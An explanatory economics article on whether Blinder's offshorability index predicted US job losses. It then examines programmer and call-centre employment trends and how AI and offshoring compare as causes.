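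The index supported Blinder's claim that offshorability has little to do with skill. Its rank correlation was 0.08 with education and 0.01 with wages, so offshorable jobs required about as much education and paid about as much as other jobs on average. However, the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14 percent less than their workers' education would predict. Few of these jobs had moved abroad by 2004, so Blinder suggested that the mere possibility of foreign competition might already be holding wages down.

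### Inferring it from the map

In *Tradable Services* (2005), Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer used the geographic clustering of jobs to identify tradable services, and so tried to avoid judging occupations one at a time. They reasoned that a service Americans already trade with one another could probably also be traded across a border. Insurance jobs cluster in Hartford because companies there sell to the whole country, while child care jobs are spread out because every town needs its own.

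Jensen and Kletzer measured the geographic concentration of each occupation with a version of the Gini coefficient, which is close to 0 when jobs follow local demand and rises as they concentrate in a few places. They counted occupations with a coefficient of at least 0.1 as tradable. *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (2010) reports that 28 percent of US workers were in tradable occupations in 2000, including 96 percent of workers in legal occupations and 7 percent of those in office and administrative support. Blinder quoted the last two percentages as ratings for lawyers and data entry keyers, although they appear to be shares for the whole groups. Data entry keyers were still classed as non-tradable, which Blinder thought was plainly wrong.

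The method fails for clerks because it relies on where companies had put their workers by 2000. Businesses everywhere employed their own clerks, so clerks were spread across the country whether or not their work had to be done locally. Clustering can also mislead in the other direction. Casino dealers cluster in places like Atlantic City because the casinos are there, but nobody can deal cards in those casinos from another country.

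Jensen and Kletzer acknowledged many of these problems and built a second index from eleven O*NET activities, such as processing information and caring for others. It ranked data entry keyers seventh of 457 service occupations, medical transcriptionists ninth and barbers last, but it also ranked workers who weigh and measure goods sixth. When they divided occupations into three groups by each method, only 41 percent fell into the same group both times.

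They also disagreed with Blinder about what tradability would mean for Americans. The occupations they rated most tradable tended to have well-educated workers, and the United States is good at exporting skilled work, so statisticians and actuaries might gain foreign customers instead of losing their jobs to workers abroad. VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable?* later raised the same possibility in its title. In *The Tradability of Services*, Gervais and Jensen (2013) found that wages and productivity were higher on average in tradable industries, which fits this view but does not establish which way the jobs would move.

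### Asking the workers

Blinder and Alan Krueger, another Princeton economist, then surveyed 2,513 people in the summer of 2008. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) reports three estimates of the share of jobs that were offshorable, all close to Blinder's range. The estimate was 25 percent based on people's direct answers about whether their work could be done remotely, 27.5 percent when inferred from their answers about face-to-face contact, and about 23 percent when professional coders judged how people described their jobs.

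Coders and workers agreed more closely on the total share of offshorable jobs than on which jobs those were. Coders thought that 81 percent of production jobs were offshorable, while only 14 percent of production workers said they could do their work remotely. For managers and business and financial staff, the coders' figure was 16 percent and the workers' was 46 percent. Overall, only 8 percent of jobs counted as offshorable by both measures. Blinder and Krueger trusted the coders more, partly because factory workers may not have considered that the whole factory could move. The choice is less obvious for office work, since office workers know what their jobs involve. Only 18 percent of the households the survey tried to reach responded, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the details.

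Coders considered 6.5 percent of jobs that require an occupational licence offshorable, compared with 24 percent of other jobs. Surprisingly, routine jobs were less offshorable than others. By the workers' own answers, the share was 18 percent for jobs made up mostly of short, repetitive tasks and 32 percent for the rest. Many routine jobs, such as cleaning, have to be done in a particular place, while much complicated work is done on a screen. A job that is easy to offshore is therefore not necessarily easy to automate.

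The survey found no systematic effect of offshorability on wages or on the chance of being laid off. The least offshorable jobs tended to pay the least after allowing for education, experience and other differences, but the three measures otherwise gave conflicting patterns. This casts doubt on the 14 percent wage penalty Blinder had found when comparing occupations.

### Ozimek's test

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Adam Ozimek, chief economist of Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, compared Blinder's scores with job growth over the previous decade for the 414 occupations he could match. The growth data came from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. If offshoring had displaced many Americans, occupations with high scores should have grown more slowly than the rest.

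Ozimek found no statistically significant relationship between an occupation's score on Blinder's index and its job growth. This held whether or not he gave larger occupations more weight, and whether or not he included the occupations Blinder had considered impossible to offshore.

Ozimek did find a strong relationship between Blinder's scores and working from home. The share of American workers who mainly worked from home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had scored highest. Blinder had been good at identifying jobs that people could do remotely. Ozimek attributed this pattern to companies using the new technology to hire remote workers inside the United States.

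Ben Casselman of the New York Times wrote about the results under the headline "The White-Collar Job Apocalypse That Didn't Happen". According to the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Ozimek had data for 26 of the highly offshorable occupations. Fifteen grew, including actuaries, and eleven shrank, including data entry workers. The 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while the occupations in Category II gained more than 1.5 million.

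Simanaitis Says (2019), a blog that discusses the article, quotes Blinder as saying that "in retrospect I missed the boat" on work that had moved within the country, to places such as Columbus, Ohio, and Ann Arbor, Michigan. His three questions in 2007 covered whether a job was tied to an American location or to its work unit, but not where an employer would put a job tied to neither. Employers could already choose a cheaper American town. Companies were moving back offices to the Midwest in the 1990s, and Blinder's own burglar alarm provider had moved to Indiana.

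### How much the test can show

In Blinder's defence, he never forecast how many jobs would leave. He wrote repeatedly that only a fraction of offshorable jobs would move, so a job that could have gone to India in 2007 but was still in Chicago in 2017 does not contradict him. He also allowed a decade or two for jobs to become offshorable, and Ozimek looked at about one decade.

This defence holds for the 22 to 29 percent estimate but not for everything Blinder wrote. In 2006 he predicted that offshorable jobs would become a much smaller share of the workforce. In the 2007 paper he found almost no correlation between his scores and the government's projections of job growth to 2014, and suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than projected. Elsewhere, Blinder (2007) explained that by calling offshoring a "big deal" he meant major changes in what Americans do for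 a living, and almost certainly in job security. Ozimek's results are evidence against these predictions about employment, at least for the first decade.

The totals that Casselman reported are less reassuring than they seem, because Category I, the most offshorable group, lost jobs while Category II gained them. Category II's gain of 1.5 million was about 7 percent of the 20.7 million jobs it had in 2004. As a rough illustration, if the 8.2 million jobs in Category I had grown at the same rate, they would have increased by about 600,000 instead of falling by up to 200,000, a gap of as much as 800,000. The real gap could be quite different, because Ozimek had data for fewer than half of the occupations in Category I. Offshoring would not explain all of it either, since software was also replacing clerks. Still, an average over 414 occupations, most of which were never candidates for offshoring,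 can hide a weak result among the most offshorable ones.

More fundamentally, job growth does not show what would have happened without offshoring. The number of programmers in Boston might have grown faster if companies had been unable to hire in Bangalore. Or cheaper programming abroad could have allowed companies to start projects that then employed more Americans. Ozimek's comparison cannot distinguish these cases, but it does rule out the outcome most people feared, a sharp fall in employment across offshorable occupations as a group.

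Upwork makes its money from remote work, so Ozimek's conclusion suited its interests. This matters little for the main test, which anyone can repeat because it uses public data and someone else's index. It matters more for the evidence from Upwork's own platform. Ozimek reports that American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, and that clients elsewhere had hired about as many Americans as Indians over five years. These figures suggest that shared language and culture are worth paying for even when cheaper workers are easy to hire. But the figures count freelancers, not hours or pay, and companies do not usually staff large back offices through Upwork.

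Ozimek probably also overstated the role of working from home. The increase from 3.3 to 5.2 percent is about 2 percent of workers, while Blinder had classified at least 22 percent of jobs as offshorable. Even if every additional home worker had an offshorable job, most people in such jobs were still going to a workplace in 2017. Casselman reports that Ozimek suspects many more were in satellite offices or working for outside contractors, but most offshorable jobs may not have moved at all.

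### Remote work after 2020

Ozimek expected remote work to keep growing gradually as younger managers, who were more comfortable with it, replaced older ones. The pandemic made the change much more abrupt. In the spring of 2020 employers sent large numbers of office workers home and had to learn to assign, check and discuss work without meeting in person. McKinsey had blamed the slow pace of offshoring in 2005 largely on managers' attitudes and operational problems inside companies. If those were the main obstacles, offshoring should have become easier after 2020, since employers who were used to managing an accountant remotely might also consider hiring one abroad.

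White-collar employment did weaken later. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that a group of industries including banking, insurance, software, media, consulting, accounting and law added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost an average of 191,000 a year in the three years to early 2026. The growth covers most of the decade Ozimek studied, so he ran his test in good years for office work. The losses fall in the second of the two decades Blinder allowed.

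These declines are not yet evidence that Blinder was right. The counts are by industry, so they don't show whether a bank cut tellers, who have to be in the branch, or programmers, who do not. Some employers were also correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, although Axios notes that more than three years of decline suggests another cause as well. The economist Gad Levanon, whose analysis Axios draws on, points out that these industries are unusually open to standardised processes and to automation, including AI. Standardising a process is also the first step in moving it abroad, so the automation and offshoring explanations predict losses in many of the same offices.

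Repeating Ozimek's test with occupations in the 2020s would not fully separate the effects of offshoring and AI either. Programmers and data entry keyers have the highest possible score on Blinder's index, and both are near the top of lists of jobs exposed to AI. If employment in these occupations falls, the index alone cannot show whether offshoring or AI was the cause.

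## Computer programmers

Computer programmers had the top score on Blinder's index. U.S. employers reported 530,730 programmers in 2000 and 92,230 in May 2025, a fall of 83 percent. But over the same period the number of software developers, whose work overlaps with programmers', more than doubled. The two occupations together grew by 52 percent.

| | Programmers (employer survey) | Developers (employer survey) | Both | Full-time programmers (household survey) |
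|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 530,730 | 639,250 | 1,169,980 | 689,000 |
| 2003 | 431,640 | 677,900 | 1,109,540 | 492,000 |
| 2004 | 412,090 | 743,910 | 1,156,000 | 516,000 |
| 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 | 1,780,120 | 352,000 |

The employer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, its estimates for May 2003, its *May 2004 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The household figures come from the *Employed full time* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

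The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes software developers from computer programmers. Developers find out what users need and design the software, and programmers turn the design into code. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a careers guide the bureau updated in August 2026, acknowledges that some developers write the code themselves. The bureau's guide for 2004 made much the same distinction but called developers "software engineers".

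Some programmers thought the distinction between programmers and software engineers was artificial. Greenspun (2010), a programmer and blogger, noticed that the bureau expected software engineering to be among the fastest-growing occupations to 2018 but the number of programmers to fall by 3 percent. He suspected officials of inventing a class of "mere programmers".

### Why the number of programmers fell

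No study seems to have divided the decline by cause, but the two surveys allow a rough estimate. In the household survey, people describe their own jobs, and the count of full-time programmers fell by 49 percent between 2000 and 2025. If the employer count had fallen by the same proportion, it would be about 271,000 instead of 92,230. The difference of about 180,000 is two-fifths of the total decline in the employer survey. It probably consists mostly of people who still call themselves programmers but whose employers have given them another title.

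The dot-com crash came at the start of the period. Programmer employment fell by 73,000, or 14 percent, between 2000 and 2002. Over the same two years, the number of engineers writing applications software fell by 5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2002 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and full-time employment in all computer and mathematical occupations fell by 9 percent, according to FRED. A crash would be expected to cause a slump across the whole field. Programmer employment may have fallen further partly because year-2000 repairs, which were mostly coding, had just ended, so 2000 was an unusually high starting point.

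Between 2002 and May 2004, the number of applications engineers employed rose 19 percent, while the number of programmers fell 10 percent. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, programmers lost 68,000 jobs between 2002 and 2005, while four other computer occupations on Blinder's list gained 210,570. Cato took this as evidence that Blinder's fears were groundless. But companies would produce the same pattern by sending coding to India and keeping design at home, and the people who lost their jobs did not necessarily get the new ones.

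Global Insight estimated that offshoring eliminated 104,000 American computing jobs between 2000 and 2003. Programming employment fell by 99,000 over the same years. Offshoring would explain that entire decline if all the jobs in the estimate were programmers' jobs, but only about 19,000 of it if programmers' losses were proportionate to their 18 percent share of computing jobs. The true figure was probably well above 19,000, because coding was the easiest computing work to specify in writing and send abroad.

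Ron Hira of the Rochester Institute of Technology wrote in a Population Reference Bureau article (2008) that offshoring firms used American guest-worker visas to help transfer the work. Some of the programmers employers counted in the United States may therefore have been there to learn a job before taking it abroad.

The work also changed. Software engineers earned 16 percent more than programmers on average in 2000 and 20 percent more in 2004. In 2025 developers earned $148,100, 41 percent more than programmers, who earned $105,170. If employers had simply relabelled typical programmers as developers, their lower pay would have reduced the developers' average. The widening gap suggests that "programmer" increasingly meant a narrower, less valued job.

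Offshoring contributed to that change. When a company sent its coding to Bangalore, the Americans who remained wrote specifications, checked the results and dealt with users, which is close to the bureau's description of a developer. The bureau did not try to separate the two causes either. *Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers* (Levine, 2008) reports that the bureau attributed slower expected growth in professional and business services mainly to productivity gains and offshore outsourcing together.

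Of the 438,500 programming jobs that disappeared from the employer survey, perhaps 180,000 were relabelled and at most 73,000 were lost in the crash. That leaves about 185,000 to be explained by offshoring and changes in the work. These numbers are rough, and the categories overlap because some offshoring took place during the crash.

The bureau did not predict the decline. In *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006*, it expected the number of programmers to grow by 23 percent, from 568,000 to 697,000. In an edition of *Computer Programmers*, another of its careers guides, it forecast growth of 12 percent from 2010 to 2020, while noting that the work could be done from anywhere in the world. The household count hardly changed between 2010 and 2019, then fell by 9 percent in 2020.

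### How employment can grow while coding moves abroad

When companies need less American labour to produce each program, software also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it. Whether employment rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that American labour per unit of software falls by a fraction *s* and the price by a fraction *p*. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond. With an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity they buy by about 1 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 by about 2 percent. The quantity sold is then multiplied by (1 − *p*)^(−*e*). Employment is labour per unit times the number of units, so it is multiplied by

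(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^(−*e*)

If labour per unit falls by 30 percent and the price falls by 20 percent, employment falls by 12.5 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 1 (0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875) and rises by about 9 percent when it is 2 (0.7 / 0.64 = 1.09). Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.6.

However, a 20 percent price cut is optimistic for offshoring, because the company still has to pay the foreign programmers. Hira put labour at up to about 70 percent of costs for information technology firms. If a company moves 30 percent of its hours abroad and pays half as much for them, its labour bill falls by 15 percent and its total costs by 10.5 percent. Even if it passes the whole saving on to customers, the elasticity of demand would have to be 3.2 to keep American employment unchanged. AI could lower the price by more for the same reduction in American labour, because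 the company pays nobody for the hours it replaces, although the software costs something to run.

| | *s* | *p* | Employment if *e* = 1 | Employment if *e* = 2 | Elasticity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.30 | 0.20 | −12.5% | +9% | 1.6 |
| Offshoring at half the cost | 0.30 | 0.105 | −22% | −13% | 3.2 |
| AI replaces 30% of hours | 0.30 | 0.21 | −11% | +12% | 1.5 |
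| AI replaces 90% of hours | 0.90 | 0.63 | −73% | −27% | 2.3 |

The AI rows exclude the cost of running the software and are again based on the assumption that labour is 70 percent of costs. Under these assumptions, AI is better for employment than offshoring for a given reduction in labour, but much worse if it replaces nearly all labour. The price cannot fall below the 30 percent of costs that are not labour, so demand eventually stops growing enough to offset the reduction in labour.

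Cheaper programming was therefore probably not the main reason that American software employment grew after 2003. Companies and consumers also found many new uses for software, on the web and later on phones, and would have wanted more of it even at the same price. In the offshoring example with an elasticity of 1, demand at a given price would have to grow by 28 percent to make up for the lost jobs, a modest amount for software over a decade or two. The formula leaves out such growth, so it cannot by itself predict what will happen to developers under AI.

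### Coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a software task with little supervision. A developer describes in ordinary English what the software should do. The agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The developer then reviews the changes. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while someone typed. By late 2026 the best agents could often complete work on their own that would take an experienced developer a full day or longer, and companies could run many of them at once.

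Working with an agent has much in common with working with a supplier in Bangalore. Someone has to explain the task clearly and check the result, and checking can become the bottleneck, as it did at Radio Shack. But an agent requires no contract or long handover, and a developer who has described a task badly can correct the description and get a new version the same day. Jobs far too small to send to India are therefore worth giving to an agent.

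Agents can also write tests, suggest designs and find faults in a specification. In the 2000s, programmers whose coding moved abroad could try to switch to this work. Agents can do more of it than most offshore suppliers did, so becoming a developer may protect programmers less from AI than it did from offshoring.

### Software employment since 2022

The most alarming figure is again about programmers. Fortune (2025) reported that their number had fallen 27.5 percent, to its lowest level since 1980. Fortune noted that software developers were a separate and more varied occupation, but the distinction is easy to miss in a headline. Some of the fall has since reversed. In the household survey, the annual count of full-time programmers fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then rose to 352,000 in 2025. The survey reaches relatively few people in any one occupation, so a change over a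 year or two may be partly noise.

Crane and Soto, two Federal Reserve economists, avoided the problem of job titles in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) by grouping all occupations that involve a lot of programming. They found that employment in this group was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The group makes up about 3.7 percent of American workers, and its growth has nearly halved, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*.

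Crane and Soto allowed for growth in the industries that employ coders, because technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then cutting back could also explain the slowdown. Coder employment growth slowed by more than industry growth could explain, which points to a cause specific to the occupation. AI is a strong candidate because coding is among the tasks most exposed to it. The method does not rule out offshoring, though, since hiring more coders abroad would also slow domestic coder employment growth without slowing the industry.

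Other official figures also point to slow growth. Hashrocket's *Extracting programmer employment data from BLS*, a software consultancy's guide to the changing occupation codes, lists 1.40 million employed developers and programmers, including web developers, in 2012 and 1.67 million in 2018, or growth of about 3 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections that start from 2024 employment use a base of 1,693,800 developers, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and 121,200 programmers, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers*. Its next projections start from 1,717,800 developers and 110,800 programmers in 2025. Developers gained 24,000 jobs and programmers lost 10,400, so the two together grew by less than 1 percent.

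The bureau has also lowered its growth forecast for developers, from 16 percent between 2024 and 2034 to 10 percent between 2025 and 2035. It now expects about 69,000 fewer developer jobs in 2035 than it had previously forecast for 2034. It still expects companies to need developers to build AI products, robotics and security software. It expects the number of programmers to fall by 7 percent. Given the bureau's record on programmers, these forecasts could be too high or too low.

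So far, employment has held up better than it did after 2000, when computing jobs as a whole fell by 9 percent in two years. But the recovery looks worse, because the current slowdown has lasted at least three years, whereas by May 2003 employers already had more applications engineers than in 2000.

The decline has also fallen heavily on young developers. Lucas reports in *Programmer employment fell 27.5% in two years*, a post on a site for programmers, that Stanford researchers found employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20 percent from its 2022 peak. Levine recorded a similar worry in 2008, when some observers feared that companies would offshore the entry-level jobs in which graduates had learned their trade. If employers hire fewer beginners, total employment can keep growing for years before the shortage of experienced developers becomes obvious.

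### Students

The crash and the publicity about offshoring turned many students away from computing. According to the Education Department, American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and about 38,000 in 2009. The number did not return to its 2004 level until around 2015. Most of the class of 2009 had entered university in 2005, the year after the controversy over offshoring. Levine noted that people had been advised for years to learn computer skills, only to find that computer jobs were among those newly at risk.

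Computing later became one of the most popular subjects. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, MarketWatch reports in *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in the class below. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than the year before, a fall of almost 14 percent, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

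Computing enrolment also fell nationally in autumn 2026, continuing an earlier decline. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports falls of 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Overall undergraduate enrolment grew by 0.6 percent, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent.

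AI is unlikely to be the only cause, particularly for graduate students. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of study and new limits on federal graduate loans. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7 percent across all subjects.

Employers had more than twice as many developers in 2025 as in 2004, so students who avoided computing in 2005 missed a long expansion. Students who avoid it in 2026 may make the same mistake. But the computing graduates of 2009 entered a field that still needed beginners to write code, which is the work AI agents now do best.

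### The Indian suppliers

In the early 2000s, America lost programming jobs while Indian suppliers grew rapidly. Infosys had about 72,000 employees in 2007. It had 332,542 at the end of September 2026, only 551 more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

Hiring has picked up a little. *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that India's five largest information technology firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026. Three of the five, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and HCLTech, together employ 1.16 million people, so the increase is less than 1.4 percent of the five firms' workforce. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) cites experts who doubt that the increase marks a return of steady demand.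 Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reports a 3 percent fall in headcount at major technology companies in 2026, based on data from the staffing firm Xpheno. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' own figures, which are better evidence for these firms.

Unlike many American employers, the Indian firms are still hiring beginners. HCLTech hired 6,136 new graduates in the July–September quarter, when its total workforce grew by 6,450, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). TCS hired 10,000 but grew by only 4,458, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). The rest of its workforce therefore shrank by more than 5,500 in three months. Hiring low-paid graduates while experienced people leave lowers the average wage.

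The firms are also using AI to do more with the staff they have. Most maintained or improved their profit margins in the same quarter, partly through AI-led productivity measures, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). TCS's margin stayed at 24 percent and Infosys's at 21 percent, which suggests the gains mostly went towards covering higher costs or reducing prices for clients.

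The slow growth in India helps show whether offshoring or AI is holding back American coders, which Blinder's index could not. If American companies were moving coding abroad on the scale of the early 2000s, the big Indian suppliers should be growing fast. Instead, employment growth is weak in both countries, which fits AI or weak demand for software services better than a new wave of offshoring. However, the suppliers' figures exclude the offices that American companies run themselves in India, and some of the missing American jobs could be there.

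## Call centre workers

Call centre employment, unlike software employment, has moved in opposite directions in the countries that send work abroad and those that receive it. American employers have cut about 9 percent of their customer service representatives since 2023, while call centres in the Philippines, which answer many American calls, were still adding workers in 2025. Analysts therefore disagree about whether AI is replacing call centre workers or making it easier to hire them abroad.

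### How telephone work moved abroad

Many of today's largest call centre companies started between 1980 and 2000, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Por que os call centers não desaparecerão tão cedo quanto você pensa*. By the late 1990s they were also handling customer service and technical support for websites. Once international lines became cheap, they could send a call to Bangalore almost as easily as to Nebraska.

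India led at first, but the Philippines overtook it as the largest call centre employer around 2011, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. The Philippines was an American colony until 1946 and still uses English in schools and government. That helped with retail calls, which Dossani and Kenney had found hard to move offshore because they depended on conversation.

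Some companies, such as Dell, brought calls back because lower hourly costs did not always reduce the cost of solving a customer's problem. Rogelberg reports pay of about $243 to $1,948 a month for Filipino agents and an average of about $2,866 for Americans. At the bottom of the Philippine range, a company saves more than 90 percent of the wage, so it can still come out ahead after some misunderstandings and repeat calls. At the top, it saves about a third, before paying for management and telecoms. Agents who can handle difficult calls probably earn closer to the top of the range, so losing a few customers could cancel the saving.

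### US employment since 2000

| | Customer service representatives (employer survey) | Full-time representatives (household survey) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,907,890 | 1,502,000 |
| 2002 | 1,854,750 | 1,556,000 |
| 2005 | 2,067,700 | 1,490,000 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 1,928,000 |

The employer figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for May 2005, May 2023 and May 2025. *Customer Service Representatives* (2007), on the blog American Job Market, quotes the bureau's figure for 2000, and *Customer Service Representatives salary*, on a wage-data site, repeats the bureau's figure for 2024. The household figures are from FRED.

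By the employer count, the occupation grew by half between 2000 and 2023, including during the offshoring years. But in the household survey, the number of full-time representatives fell 13 percent between 2001 and 2004 before starting to recover.

Pay did worse than employment. The average hourly wage rose from $13.58 in 2002 to $22.40 in 2025, but after inflation it fell by about 8 percent. Foreign competition may have held wages down. The bureau has also since narrowed its definition of the job to exclude technical support, which could also have lowered the average.

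Since 2023 employers have cut 263,000 representative jobs, returning the total almost exactly to its 2015 level. The employer survey combines three years of responses, so changes appear in it slowly. The household survey shows a similar fall, of 11 percent, but nearly all of it came in 2024.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall 5.5 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 2,814,000, a loss of about 155,000, as repeated in Wagedex's *Career Outlook*. The bureau's next projections, in *Customer Service Representatives*, start from 2,666,000 in 2025, so almost all of the decline forecast for ten years happened in one. The bureau now forecasts a further 5 percent fall by 2035, mainly because of automation.

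Telemarketers fared much worse. The number employed fell from 461,890 in 2000 to 400,860 in 2005, 117,610 in 2020 and 58,430 in 2025, a drop of 87 percent overall. Blinder had rated their work highly offshorable, but offshoring was only one of their problems. From 2003 the federal Do Not Call Registry let households refuse most sales calls, and companies moved much of their selling online.

### Why many of the jobs stayed

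Many customer service representatives do not work in call centres. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 15 percent work in retail, where they may handle returns in person. Only 8 percent, or about 213,000, work in business support services, the industry that includes firms that answer calls for other companies.

Insurance companies employ another 12 percent. Representatives who give information about insurance or finance may need a state licence and several months of training rather than the usual two to four weeks. Some companies also keep their own service centres in their home country to handle complicated matters, such as refunds or insurance cover, better than their competitors.

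Demand also grew. Revenue at US contact centre firms rose from $11.3 billion in 2002 to $14.7 billion in 2007 and $22.6 billion in 2022, according to FRED's *Total Revenue for Telemarketing Bureaus and Other Contact Centers*. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and some firms may have earned part of the revenue from calls they answered abroad. Still, the American industry did not collapse when its customers gained a cheaper alternative.

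### AI as a substitute and as an aid

Customer service is near the top of the lists of jobs exposed to AI, second only to programming on Anthropic's, according to Rivard (2026), in *Could AI Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?*

An AI system can replace the agent for a whole call. It converts the customer's speech to text, identifies the request, looks up the account and makes the change, such as issuing a refund. If that fails, it transfers the call to a person. The calls it can finish tend to be shorter, so the share of labour saved is smaller than the share of calls it handles. If AI takes half of all calls, and those calls are half as long as the rest, the company needs only a third fewer hours from its agents.

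AI can also help a human agent during the call. Prompting software follows the conversation and suggests replies and documents. Accent software alters the agent's voice to sound more familiar to the caller, and translation software lets agents serve customers whose language they do not speak. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance helped support workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

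Translation and accent tools favour foreign agents because they remove disadvantages that mostly affect them, whereas prompts that make every agent 15 percent more productive do not favour any country. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, made this argument to Fortune (2026), which compared it with an earlier finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. The eBay result concerns goods, so it shows only that language can be a large barrier to trade.

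A rough calculation shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose agents work 160 hours a month and solve three problems an hour, and the Filipino agent earns $600 a month, which is in the lower part of Rogelberg's range.

| | Filipino agent | American agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $600 | $2,866 |
| Pay per hour | $3.75 | $17.91 |
| Pay per problem solved | $1.25 | $5.97 |
| The same, with 15% more problems solved | $1.09 | $5.19 |

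The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per problem resolved (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). At a little over $3, AI would be cheaper than an American agent but more expensive than a Filipino one. A company would then have good reason to automate the calls handled by its American agents first and keep its staff in Manila, or even move more of the difficult calls there.

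The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The wages don't include the cost of offices and supervisors, and an agent at the top of the Philippine range would cost about $4 per problem. Gartner could also be wrong about the price of AI, since AI of a given ability has become much cheaper over time. If it fell below $1 per problem, AI would be cheaper than both agents in the table.

### Whether the industry is shrinking

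*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, gives the most pessimistic count. Revelio relies largely on online professional profiles. It found that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year over year since at least 2009. The decline started in high-income countries.

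Revelio's best evidence for AI as the cause comes from middle-income countries. Call centre employment there grew in line with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both. Simpler forms of automation, such as apps that let customers change their own bookings, could still explain part of the gap.

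The Philippine figures seem to contradict this. The country's industry association, IBPAP, reported that contact centres and business processing added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 percent. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that AI was "fueling" the industry's expansion. He reasoned that as AI makes each call cheaper, companies serve more customers and enter more markets.

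| Source | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call centre workers worldwide | −5.3% since December 2023 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US customer service representatives, including those in shops | −9% from May 2023 to May 2025 |
| IBPAP | Philippine contact centre and business processing workers | +3.7% in 2025 |
| Slok | Apparently the whole Philippine outsourcing industry | Nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025 |

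Most of these figures can be true together. US employers cut about 130,000 representatives a year, more than twice the Philippine gain. The research firm Cavell, cited by Sellers, counted 15.3 million contact centre agents worldwide in 2025. If Revelio's percentage applies to that total, the world has lost roughly 850,000 of these jobs since the peak. The worldwide total could keep falling even if the Philippines added 60,000 jobs a year.

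Growth in the Philippines, a middle-income country, is harder to reconcile with Revelio's finding that call centres in such countries have stalled or shrunk. IBPAP's count of 1.68 million workers includes people who process claims and invoices, so the number answering telephones could be flat while the total grows. Revelio may also miss agents who have no online profile. IBPAP's figures stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest part of the decline Revelio reports.

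The Philippine figures support Slok's argument less than he suggests. He describes nearly 2 million people as call centre workers, but that is about the workforce of the entire outsourcing industry, which also includes software. To nearly double between 2016 and 2025, employment had to grow by more than 7 percent a year on average. Growth in 2025 was about half that, so the industry has slowed since AI arrived.

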